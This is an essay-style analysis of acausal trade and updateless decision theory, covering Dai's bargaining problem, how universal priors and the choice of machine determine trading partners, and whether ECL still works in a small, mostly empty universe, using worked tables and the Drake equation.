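Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) involves two agents that both exist, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi and given one of them control of a universe. The digit is odd, so the paperclip maximiser has control, but its universe is much better suited to making staples.

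| | Digit odd (true) | Digit even (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | Paperclip maximiser | Staple maximiser |
| If the controller keeps control | 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips | 10<sup>10</sup> staples |
| If the controller hands it over | 10<sup>20</sup> staples | 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips |

The staple maximiser asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. If odd and even were equally likely, the paperclip maximiser would expect 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> paperclips from swapping and 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> from keeping control. But it has checked the calculation and knows that handing over control will bring it no paperclips. Its partner is real, but what the partner offers in return could exist only if the digit were even. An agent that counts only actual outcomes therefore has no reason to trade with a real partner unless the return is also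 real.

Nesov first argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything, because both agents know the digit and can use it when they settle on a joint strategy, so the loser has nothing to offer. Dai replied that if Omega had described the game before anyone could compute the digit, it would have seemed right for each agent to rewrite itself into one that hands over control. Nesov then noticed that learning the digit makes things worse on average whichever way it turns out, which struck him as wrong. He proposed treating the problem as one for four agents, the actual winner and loser and their impossible counterparts, who would choose together using only what all four know. He ended up unsure of the right answer, and Dai said he was too.

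It is hard to say what the four agents would have in common. The impossible pair believe that the digit is even, which conflicts with every correct method of computing it, so the four can't agree on all of arithmetic. Dai raises a similar worry about how much knowledge bargainers should set aside. If they should act as though they didn't know the millionth digit, he asks, what deal would they have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2?

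A deal between parties who don't know the digit can also fail if one of them calculates it first. Suppose only the paperclip maximiser has done so. It will want to swap if the digit is even and refuse if it is odd. The staple maximiser can then infer the digit from whether it gets an offer, and it will reject any offer, since an offer means it has already won. The paperclip maximiser can save the deal only by binding itself to ignore the result.

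Dai's practical example is two people building an AI together who don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give each person's goals, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know more. They could program in both sets of goals and let the AI work out a fair division once it has done the calculations, but by then one of them may have nothing left to bargain with. Or they could follow the staple maximiser and bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Dai doesn't say which option is right.

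The choice is much easier if the same game is played many times. Suppose Omega plays Garrabrant's version with a thousand different digits of pi, about half of them odd. A player who always pays loses about $500 on the odd digits and actually collects about $500,000 on the even ones. A commenter on Dai's problem imagined many universes in which Omega sets up such contests, with the roles reversed in about half. A paperclip maximiser that hands over control in one universe can then expect staple maximisers elsewhere to do the same for its goal, which is acausal trade with partners that exist. Nesov objected that dividing many universes at once is a different problem from dividing one. Dai's version includes only one universe, where the paperclips exist only if the digit is even.

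## Who counts as a possible partner, and how does the prior decide?

An agent that trades only with real partners can look for evidence about who exists. If partners don't have to exist, every agent that anyone could describe is a candidate, and the prior-based rule selects among them by weight. Under that rule, a deal is good for an agent if what it gains, b, times the partner's weight exceeds what it gives up, c, times its own weight.

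Suppose agent 1 gives a weight of 0.1 to the worlds that contain it. Helping lowers its utility by c = 1, and being helped raises it by b = 2. It is considering two possible partners, X and Y, neither of which exists in any world that contains agent 1.

| Prior | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Deal with X | Deal with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.3 | 2 × 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.08 |
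| Second | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.08 | +0.3 |

Agent 1 deals with X under the first prior and with Y under the second. The priors differ only in two probabilities, both for worlds that agent 1 knows aren't actual, so it can't learn which prior to use by studying its own world.

These figures assume that both sides give the same amount of help. The partner also has to agree to the trade. If X uses the first prior too, it expects to gain 2 × 0.1 and lose 1 × 0.2, so it breaks even. If X gives four-fifths as much help as agent 1 does, agent 1 still expects to gain 0.22, and X expects to gain 0.04. Even Y can trade under the first prior if agent 1 gives a tenth as much help as Y does, in which case each expects to gain 0.01. The prior therefore determines how much help each candidate gets, as well as which candidates are worth helping on equal terms.

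Critics of acausal trade say there are far too many conceivable partners to consider. The weights shorten the list. On equal terms, agent 1 should deal only with candidates whose weight exceeds 0.05, and since all the weights add up to one, at most 17 candidates in separate worlds can qualify. But if agent 1's own weight were one in a million, almost two million could qualify. An agent would also need to know the weights to identify the qualifying candidates.

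### The universal prior

The best-known proposal for setting the weights is the universal prior, which Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It assumes that a computer program produces each world and gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs produce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines it for strings of 0s and 1s, which can represent a history of observations. The weight of a string x is

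λ<sub>U</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>ρ</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(ρ)</sup>,

where ℓ(ρ) is the number of binary digits in the program ρ. The sum covers every program that makes the machine U print a string beginning with x, leaving out programs that merely add digits to one already counted. U is a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The weight is roughly the chance that U would print x if someone fed it random digits. Dai's way of dividing care equally among strings of instructions follows the same scheme.

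Anyone who uses this prior has to choose the machine. In Neth's example, someone has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the next digit. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the next digit is probably a zero. But someone could design a machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction, and on that machine the next digit is probably a one.

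A small change of this kind is enough to switch agent 1's partner. The first prior favours X over Y by 20 to 1, and the second favours Y by the same ratio, so the two differ by a factor of 400, which is less than 2<sup>9</sup>. If changing the machine makes Y's program nine binary digits shorter relative to X's, the deal switches from X to Y. Nine binary digits is about the length of one typed character, and a program that produces a whole world would presumably be much longer.

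Nobody has found a convincing way to single out one universal machine as natural, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, say that no answer is in sight. One could accept only machines that a standard reference machine can imitate with a short program, but someone then has to choose the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) spreads the prior over all universal machines. This gives priors of the same kind as Solomonoff's, but someone still has to choose how to weight the machines.

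The universal prior also assumes that every world is computable. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi recalls Dai asking what we should think if an advanced and otherwise trustworthy alien civilisation told us it had a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so the universal prior gives zero weight to worlds that contain such a device. If we used this prior, no evidence could persuade us that the aliens were telling the truth. Under the trading rule, an agent in such a world would never be worth helping, however much it offered. A computable partner always has some weight, though changing the machine can make that weight very small.

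Matolcsi also asks whether the program has to produce a whole world or only one agent's observations. A program that produces one agent's observations must specify that agent's location as well as the laws of its universe. If specifying a partner's location takes 30 more bits than specifying agent 1's, the partner gets about a billionth of agent 1's weight, even if both universes have equally simple laws. Weighting whole worlds avoids this penalty, so a trader needs to decide whether to weight worlds or observations.

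### Why convergence doesn't help

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes the weights by a limited factor. Suppose one agent gives the true hypothesis a thousand times less weight, relative to a rival hypothesis, than another agent does. If each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under the rival, ten observations make up the difference. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice matters only for short sequences of data, and that placing existing scientific knowledge at the start of the sequence reduces the problem.

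This is a good reply for an agent that updates and has plenty of evidence, but an updateless agent keeps its original weights. Two updateless agents, each with a different prior from the table, could make the same predictions about every experiment they run and still trade with different partners after a million observations.

Updating wouldn't settle the choice between X and Y either, because it would give both a weight of zero. Putting scientific knowledge into the prior has the same effect if that knowledge includes the fact that X and Y never existed.

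Even agents that update may not converge. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so real agents would have to use approximations, and Neth shows that computable approximations don't always converge. Defenders can appeal to convergence or to usable approximations, but not both.

Leike and Hutter prove a more troubling result about agents that act as well as predict. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that updates a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any policy that a program can carry out, however foolish, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the prior puts about 99% of its weight on a world that looks ordinary while AIXI obeys the policy but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys. The expected reward for disobeying is then less than 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more from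 obeying. Obeying never produces evidence against this world, so the world's weight never falls. A prior like this could make an agent help X, or anyone else, for as long as the agent existed.

An updateless agent doesn't need such a carefully designed prior to go wrong. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines a prior that gives a weight of 1/2 to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for having an updating policy. If the lizards pay $20,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth, then under this prior refusing is worth $10,000 on average, while paying Omega is worth only $2,475, half of the usual $4,950. So the updateless agent refuses, even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. An agent that updated would soon stop considering the lizards. Demski points out that broad priors, including the universal one, give appreciable weight to many strange worlds, and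 that agents need broad priors to learn.

### Why there is no neutral prior

Weights that contained no information would avoid these choices, but Norton (2010) argues in *Cosmic Confusions* that no probability distribution can express complete neutrality. He considers other universes that have our laws of physics but different values of Planck's constant, h, about which we have no evidence. Neutrality then seems to require that h is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. But we know equally little about the square root of h, so it should be as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, which means that h should be as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 4. The range from 1 to 4 must then be as probable as each of the three equal parts that make it up, which is possible only if they all have probability zero.

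Norton says that spreading probability thinly over many claims doesn't express neutrality about them, because a low probability for a claim means a high probability that it is false. Having no evidence about a claim is different from having strong evidence against it. He represents neutrality by giving every undecided claim the same value, and these values don't add up as probabilities do.

Under the trading rule, agent 1 refuses the deal when Y's weight is 0.01, whether that number reflects a reason to think Y's world unlikely or was chosen in complete ignorance. Agent 1 couldn't use Norton's neutral value instead, because the rule requires a ratio between the partner's weight and agent 1's own.

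Another way to represent ignorance is with a set of probability distributions, though Norton rejects this too. If agent 1's set contained both priors in the table, and the agent made only deals that were acceptable under every prior in the set, it would not trade on equal terms with either X or Y.

Norton's argument shows that agent 1 can't choose partners from total ignorance, which undermines the hope that an agent could be fair to all possible partners by starting without opinions. It doesn't refute someone who reads the weights as a measure of care, since that person never claimed to be neutral.

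Arbitrary opinions can matter to an updating agent too. Norton imagines a quantity with infinitely many possible values, where an agent arbitrarily assigns a prior probability of 0.00095 to the 135th value and 0.00005 to the 136th. Evidence then rules out all the other values. The agent is now 95% sure of the 135th value, but this confidence comes entirely from the arbitrary ratio between the two priors.

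### When does an agent fix its prior?

Which partners remain depends partly on when an updateless agent fixes its prior. Suppose a third species had an even chance of evolving on a moon of species 1's planet, regardless of the outcome of the early accident that decided between species 1 and species 2. With b = 10 and c = 1, the deals are worth the following to species 1.

| When species 1 fixes its prior | Deal with species 2 | Deal with the moon species |
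|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 10 × 1/2 − 1/2 = +4.5 | +4.5 |
| On coming into existence | 10 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 × 1/2 − 1 = +4 |
| On first reflecting about trade, after finding the moon lifeless | −1 | −1 |

The earliest starting point allows the most partners, but nobody exists yet to hold the prior, and the problem of which machine to use is most severe. Armstrong's late customer starts when it comes into existence, but what a creature knows then depends on what evolution or a designer has built into it. Starting at first reflection makes the answer depend on accidents of history. If one civilisation thinks of trade before it examines its moon and another thinks of it only afterwards, only the first will help the moon species.

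Demski discusses which prior to give an AI whose human designers have somehow identified the correct human values. An imaginary opponent suggests using exactly our own, because a broader prior would lead the AI to make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might lead it to refuse bargains we would accept. Demski replies that we don't know what our own prior is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that stayed evenly divided between them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one, we would want the AI to find out which is right and update on the answer. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they would endorse.

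Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can determine which information should affect its actions. An agent whose actions depend on more information can respond better to its circumstances, but others can also exploit that dependence. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. Soto agreed, but said that the prior still has to determine in advance how the agent's actions will depend on what it learns, and different priors will give different answers.

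One commenter proposed that agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, although they would lose some bargains that depend on mathematical facts. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't settle the weights of X and Y, which agent 1 can't work out by thinking harder. Soto also doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, or that all other agents would agree to respect it.

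### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

An agent cannot give any weight to a kind of partner it has never conceived of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a new possibility. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its existing plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with had it known of the possibility, then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with its past actions.

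Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Each can dare or swerve. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare whatever it does, which gives her 0, and dares if it foresees that she would give way, which gives her −1. A "crazy" predictor always dares, so against it Alice gets −10 for daring and −1 for swerving. If p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p and giving way has a payoff of −1, so she should give way when p is above 1/10.

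Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to always dare. When the predictor unexpectedly dares, she realizes it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway, and crashes if the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the start. If that probability is 1/2, daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. If it is 1/50, daring would have been worth −0.2, so she dares, even though the predictor in front of her is almost certainly crazy. In either case, she corrects an omission in her prior without updating on the predictor's move.

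Open-mindedness also makes Alice exploitable. If an ordinary predictor knows she will give way once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare so that she thinks of them, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant in which an agent refuses to change its policy if doing so would let others exploit it. They prefer the exploitable version because an agent that endorses its revised prior should want the policy that is best under that prior.

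They leave open how to set the revised prior. One popular idea is to keep the ratios between the old possibilities the same. If agent 1 became aware of a third candidate, Z, and gave it a weight of 0.3, it would multiply all its other weights by 0.7. Its own weight would fall to 0.07 and X's to 0.14, so the deal with X would be worth 0.21 instead of 0.3. Multiplying every weight by the same number never changes whether an old deal is worthwhile, so becoming aware of new possibilities could add partners but not remove any. The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this can't be a general rule, because a new possibility may change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. After thinking of Z, agent 1 might conclude that worlds like X's are much less likely than it had supposed.

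Letting an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities is the most sensible way to handle them, since a closed-minded agent can lose a great deal because of what it failed to imagine early on. But this makes trade harder, because X has to predict which ideas will occur to agent 1 and how they will change its weights, as well as what agent 1 would do under its present prior.

### Partners with different priors

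Both sides have to approve a deal, and each judges it by its own weights. Suppose two agents each give a weight of 0.9 to their own world and 0.05 to the other's, with b = 10 and c = 1. Each values the deal at 10 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.4, so both refuse.

Changing the terms doesn't help, because each agent gains only if it receives more than 1.8 times as much help as it gives, and this can't be true of both. In general, a trade is possible only if the two agents' ratios of own weight to partner's weight multiply to less than (b/c)<sup>2</sup>. Here each ratio is 18, so the product is 324, which is more than the limit of 100. If the agents shared a prior, the ratios would multiply to exactly 1, so some terms would suit both whenever b is greater than c.

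Agents may well favour their own worlds in this way. If each uses a universal prior, its choice of machine will probably reflect the surroundings in which it learned to think. Suppose each agent's machine describes its own world in three fewer bits than the other's world. The ratios are then 8 each, their product is 64, and a trade is possible. With a difference of four bits, the ratios are 16 each, their product is 256, and no trade is possible.

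An outsider who averaged the two priors would give each world a weight of 0.475 and value the deal at 4.275 for each agent. But neither agent has a reason to adopt the average, because doing so would commit it to a deal that loses 0.4 by its own weights. The agents can't reach a common prior by bargaining if each judges the bargain by the prior it already has.

Agents might reach a shared prior by reflection. In a comment on Demski's post, one of the three people who proposed open-minded updatelessness said that an agent might revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors, and that this could lead to an "objective" prior, if there is such a thing. If every thoughtful agent arrived at the same principles, they would all share a prior without communicating. But how simple a hypothesis is depends on the machine used to measure simplicity, and Norton's rescaling argument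 shows that treating all possibilities equally depends on how one describes them, so neither principle yields a unique prior.

Greater intelligence may not lead to agreement either. Soto says he has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on beliefs that allow them to coordinate. He compares the problem to Go, where improving makes it easier for a player to beat a human but not a copy of itself. Agents that are better at finding ways to cooperate are also better at finding ways to get a larger share.

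A common prior is easier to justify between two machines that the same engineer might have built, because both could inherit the engineer's weights. But few possible partners share an origin in this way.

### Does it matter if the weights are arbitrary?

Critics can object that a rule gives no guidance if its preference between X and Y depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Matolcsi makes a similar complaint about ordinary beliefs. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi wants a better answer than "some machine makes this a reasonable estimate".

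Such arbitrariness is acceptable under the caring reading in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* People don't need a proof to prefer chocolate to vanilla, and perhaps an agent doesn't need one to care more about X's world than Y's. This is a reasonable defence of an agent that already has stable weights, but it is less help to someone who is still deciding what weights to have and can't use the trading rule until they do.

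Even people who think priors are subjective don't always treat them as a matter of taste. Demski thinks choosing a prior requires some standard beyond accuracy, somewhat as moral questions do. A defender of arbitrary weights can answer that such a standard would also express our values, the ones we hold after careful thought. But two people might still have different weights after careful thought, and if one of them helps X and the other helps Y, neither can show that the other is mistaken.

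Arbitrary values also cause more trouble in trade than in individual choice. Someone who likes vanilla can eat it whatever other people prefer. But agent 1's concern for X's world achieves nothing unless X has enough concern for agent 1's world to help in return, and if their weights are arbitrary, agent 1 has little reason to expect that. Agent 1 could estimate how common each prior is among agents like X, but that estimate would depend on its own prior.

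## How much acausal trade is left if the universe is small and mostly empty?

Dealing only with real partners lets an agent ignore imaginary ones, but it may leave humanity with few distant partners or none if reality is a single finite universe in which civilisations hardly ever arise. Astronomers have so far found no sign of life beyond Earth.

### How rare are civilisations?

Estimates usually start from the Drake equation,

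N = R · f<sub>p</sub> · n<sub>e</sub> · f<sub>l</sub> · f<sub>i</sub> · f<sub>c</sub> · L,

where N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect today. R is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction f<sub>l</sub> of habitable planets, intelligence develops on a fraction f<sub>i</sub> of those, and a fraction f<sub>c</sub> of intelligent species become detectable. L is the number of years for which they stay detectable.

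Most people who use the Drake equation put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this makes other civilisations look far more certain than they are. Suppose there are nine factors, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. But if you repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

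Sandberg and colleagues then apply this method to the real factors. Astronomers know roughly how many stars form and have planets, but nobody knows how readily life begins. They centre their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They count humanity as alone if the expected number of civilisations is below one.

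| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses for each factor, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

These figures describe how much we know about the factors, and Sandberg and colleagues say they don't show that we are alone. An online critic objects that multiplying many fractions that can't exceed one favours an empty universe, and that slightly different assumptions about the origin of life give totally different results. The result does depend almost entirely on the origin of life. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about that one leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable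 universe. Until someone can explain how life began, the 38% mostly reflects how wide a range of values one thinks reasonable for that factor.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) objects that the estimate leaves out our own civilisation, the only one we know about. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance that at least one arises is 1 − e<sup>−n</sup>. This chance is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so they discard those values as too hard to reconcile with humanity's existence. Using the same ranges as Sandberg and colleagues, they first find a 26% chance that n is below one, instead of 38%. After they discard the low values, that chance falls to 2.4%.

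This doesn't mean there is a 97.6% chance that anyone else exists. If n is exactly one, that chance, given that we exist, is only 42%. The result also depends on rejecting the physicist Brandon Carter's widely accepted argument that we can learn nothing from our existence about how easily life begins, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did. Baak and Snoek side with Daniel Whitmire, who thinks we should ask how likely the evidence was before it occurred. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by how likely ten heads were before the tosses, even though we now know the result.

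Even if Whitmire is right, our existence is surprising only if life had few chances to arise in the whole of reality. In a large enough universe, some civilisation would arise, and might see no others, even if the expected number in each region the size of the observable universe were tiny. Whitmire's argument therefore counts most heavily against a universe that is both small and nearly lifeless, which is the worst case for acausal trade. Anyone who accepts Carter's argument has to take that case more seriously.

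The Drake equation also undercounts possible trading partners, because they needn't be detectable or alive at the same time as us. If a typical civilisation lasts a million years and the galaxy has been habitable for ten billion, about 10,000 civilisations have ended for each one active now. But a factor of 10,000 makes little difference to an estimate uncertain by 50 orders of magnitude.

### How big is the universe?

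The observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us, contains about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars, and nobody can see what lies beyond it. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, lists several theories on which there is far more. Space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model. The universe may go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, or new universes with different physical constants may keep forming. According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, Tegmark and Brian Greene have claimed that an infinite universe where matter is spread roughly evenly contains every possible arrangement of particles infinitely many times. Such a universe would contain partners, but one that is merely very large might not. If one civilisation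 arises per 10<sup>30</sup> regions the size of ours, which the ranges of Sandberg and colleagues allow, even a universe a billion times larger than the part we see would probably contain no one else. Present observations don't settle how large the universe is.

### What ECL does with a large universe

Oesterheld's proposal, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), combines Hofstadter's superrationality with the idea that the universe is very large. In one of his examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. It could reduce suffering slightly further, which is worth 1 to agents who share its values, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value those things. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art lives in a world that has plenty of it but also a great deal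 of misery, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, one agent's choice to help is evidence that the other helps too, and both end up better off.

Neither agent has to model the other in particular, so Oesterheld thinks humans can cooperate this way, whereas people usually discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent AIs. Most agents are not close copies of us, and their choices may have little to do with ours, but Oesterheld relies on the large number of agents to make up for this. Even if how we reason doesn't affect 99.99% of all agents, a billion others might remain. If our cooperating makes each of those one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to do so.

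Having many partners doesn't by itself make the deal worthwhile, though. Suppose there are n partners, and each one that cooperates produces benefits worth B in total, spread evenly over the group. Each member then gets about B/n from each cooperator. If my choice makes each partner more likely to cooperate by s, my expected gain is n × s × B/n = sB, which doesn't depend on n. The number of agents also drops out of Oesterheld's sample calculation, in which all the choices match perfectly and each agent helps a fixed number of others.

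A large universe therefore helps only if it increases the total good that one act does. This can happen when many agents share a value. If a billion distant agents want happy animals to exist, the same animals satisfy all of them, so B is far larger than it would be with ten such agents.

### Where the argument fails when partners are few

Oesterheld thinks that some inhabitants of a vast universe surely reason about these puzzles as we do. If one civilisation in 10,000 does so, a universe with a million civilisations contains about a hundred that do, while a universe with ten has only about a 0.1% chance of containing even one.

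Cooperation also becomes a gamble. If we have a billion partners, each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, we can be almost certain that millions more will cooperate if we do, as long as their choices are otherwise mostly independent. With a single partner, there is a 99% chance that our cooperation makes no difference. The chance per partner is the same, but a civilisation that makes a large sacrifice for one partner will probably get nothing in return.

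In a large universe, agents can help each other in a circle. A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A, even if B could never do anything for A. Oesterheld concludes that we should sometimes benefit agents who can't benefit us. Two agents can't form such a circle, so each would have to want something that the other can provide with little sacrifice.

With few partners, it is also harder to know what they want. Oesterheld suggests studying biological and cultural evolution to work out what cooperators elsewhere are likely to value. At best, we would learn what typical civilisations value. If there are millions, acting on those values will please many of them, but a single neighbour may value something quite different.

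Finally, a partner's choice might be negatively correlated with ours, so that our cooperating would make it less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld measures this with covariance, which for two yes-or-no choices lies between −1/4 and +1/4. In a group of n agents, the average member's covariances with all the others add up to between −1/4 and (n − 1)/4. For a million agents, the total can reach about +250,000 but can't fall below −1/4, so he thinks it prudent to assume that positive correlations dominate. With only two agents, the limits are −1/4 and +1/4, so this argument no longer applies. We would need some other reason to think that the other agent reasons as we do, and not in some opposite way.

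### Betting on a large universe

Suppose we give up 1 unit of value by helping. If the universe is large, it contains a million partners. Help from each would be worth 0.0001 units to us, and our helping raises each one's probability of helping by 0.1. The expected return is then 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10 units. If the universe is small, there are no partners and we get nothing in return.

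| Credence that the universe is large | Expected return | Gain after paying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

We should accept the deal and help if our credence that space is infinite is above 0.1, and refuse if it is below. Someone who thinks infinite space is about as likely as not should therefore accept.

But the threshold depends on how large we assume the large universe is. With 10<sup>12</sup> partners on the same terms, the return would be ten million, and a credence of just over one in ten million would be enough. Someone could justify almost any sacrifice by describing a big enough universe. Philosophers call this kind of problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that it outweighs any doubt about whether they will pay it.

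Oesterheld denies that ECL is usually a case of Pascal's mugging. He compares it to drawing balls from a box of a million, where each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. A single draw probably won't be blue, but you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. Similarly, we can be confident of influencing many partners even if we probably don't influence any particular one. This deals with doubts about each partner's correlation with us, but not with doubts about the size of the universe, because in a small universe all the distant partners are missing at once.

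The problem can arise even without a multiverse. When Sandberg and colleagues take into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, they put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 85%. But their average number of civilisations per galaxy is still 0.072, because a few of the remaining possibilities contain very many civilisations. With about 10<sup>10</sup> galaxies, the average is about 700 million civilisations. If each were a partner on the terms above, the expected return from helping would be about 7,000 units for each unit given up, although we would probably be alone.

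Whether an agent should follow such an average depends, as in the insurance deals, on how fast its utility grows with the help it receives. If no amount of help could be worth more than 20 units to the agent, it should never give up 1 unit at a credence below 1/20, however many partners anyone describes.

Oesterheld argues that if a large universe is about as likely as a small one, we should act mostly as though it were large, since our choices matter much more if they are correlated with many others. He accepts that this argument doesn't hold for all values. Someone who wants to raise average welfare may have far more influence in a universe with few inhabitants, and so have reason to act as though the universe were small.

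One participant in an online discussion of ECL pointed out that small credences can also multiply our uncertainty. Suppose we give a 10% chance to having influence over a huge number of distant agents, and can't tell whether the result would be worth −5,000 or +10,000. Our expected effect then lies between −500 and +1,000, and either extreme is far larger than a known benefit of 1 close to home. Anyone who lets huge worlds dominate their decisions must also accept this uncertainty about whether they are doing good or harm.

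It seems unreasonable to base the answer on tiny credences in huge universes, because it would then depend on the largest universe anyone could describe. The case for ECL doesn't need such credences as long as an infinite universe remains a mainstream possibility in physics. If cosmologists found good evidence that the universe is small, a supporter of ECL would do better to give up distant cooperation than to justify it with tiny credences in ever larger universes.

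### The double decrease

The bet above was for a fixed amount of help, which we could only accept or decline. If agents can choose how much to give, low credences reduce trade without ending it, but Armstrong's "double decrease" makes trade shrink faster than the chance that a partner exists.

In his example, two agents can each give as much help as they like, and an agent that gives x units loses x²/2. An agent that assigns probability q to the other's existence gives q units, so it loses q²/2 and expects to receive q², for a net gain of q²/2. Halving the probability that the partner exists therefore cuts the net gain to a quarter.

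| Probability that the partner exists | Help each gives | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |

If a partner has a 0.05 probability of existing, the gain from trade is 1/400 of what it would be if the partner certainly existed. Doubts about the partner's values, or about whether the two sides would agree on fair terms, can reduce the gain in the same way.

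The number of partners can matter in a similar way. If an agent has to help each of its n partners separately, it gains 1/2 from each trade, or n/2 in all, so halving the number of partners halves the gain. But one act can sometimes help several partners. For example, a green staple pleases both an agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green things. Suppose each unit of effort benefits all n partners by 1, and the giver loses the same amount as before. If all of them match its choice, each agent should give n units, losing n²/2 and receiving n², for a net gain of n²/2. Halving the number of partners from ten to five then cuts the gain from 50 to 12.5.

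ECL gains most in a large universe from acts that please many agents at once, so those acts lose the most value if the universe is small and mostly empty. Armstrong thinks a great deal of acausal trade might still happen if the number of potential agents were absurdly high, and that it would probably have to be that high to make up for all the guesswork involved. A universe with only a handful of civilisations has too few agents to make up for it.

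### What survives in a small world

Other people on Earth certainly exist, so doubt about their existence causes no double decrease. Some writers think correlated choice already matters in daily life. Leslie's example is that people may vote partly because they ask themselves what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed. Suppose voting takes effort that I value at 1, and the chance of deciding the election makes a single vote worth 0.1. If my decision to vote is evidence that 50 more like-minded people will vote, it is worth about 5.1, so I should vote.

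Oesterheld doubts that acausal cooperation matters much on Earth. There are far fewer people than there might be agents in a multiverse, and we usually have better evidence about what they will do than our own choice provides. People can also make agreements, return favours and punish cheats, which often secures cooperation without relying on correlation. He describes Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which 97% of players defected when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when told neither. This would make sense if some players treated their own choice as evidence about the other's, since that evidence is no longer useful once they know what the other did. But researchers usually attribute the result to irrationality, and Oesterheld leans towards thinking that most people don't have strong intuitions of this kind.

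Most cooperation on Earth is not fully acausal, because the people involved may meet later, and that possibility can make cooperation sturdier. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong says his simple method of breaking up acausal trades works when one's copy is in the next universe but fails when it is in the next room.

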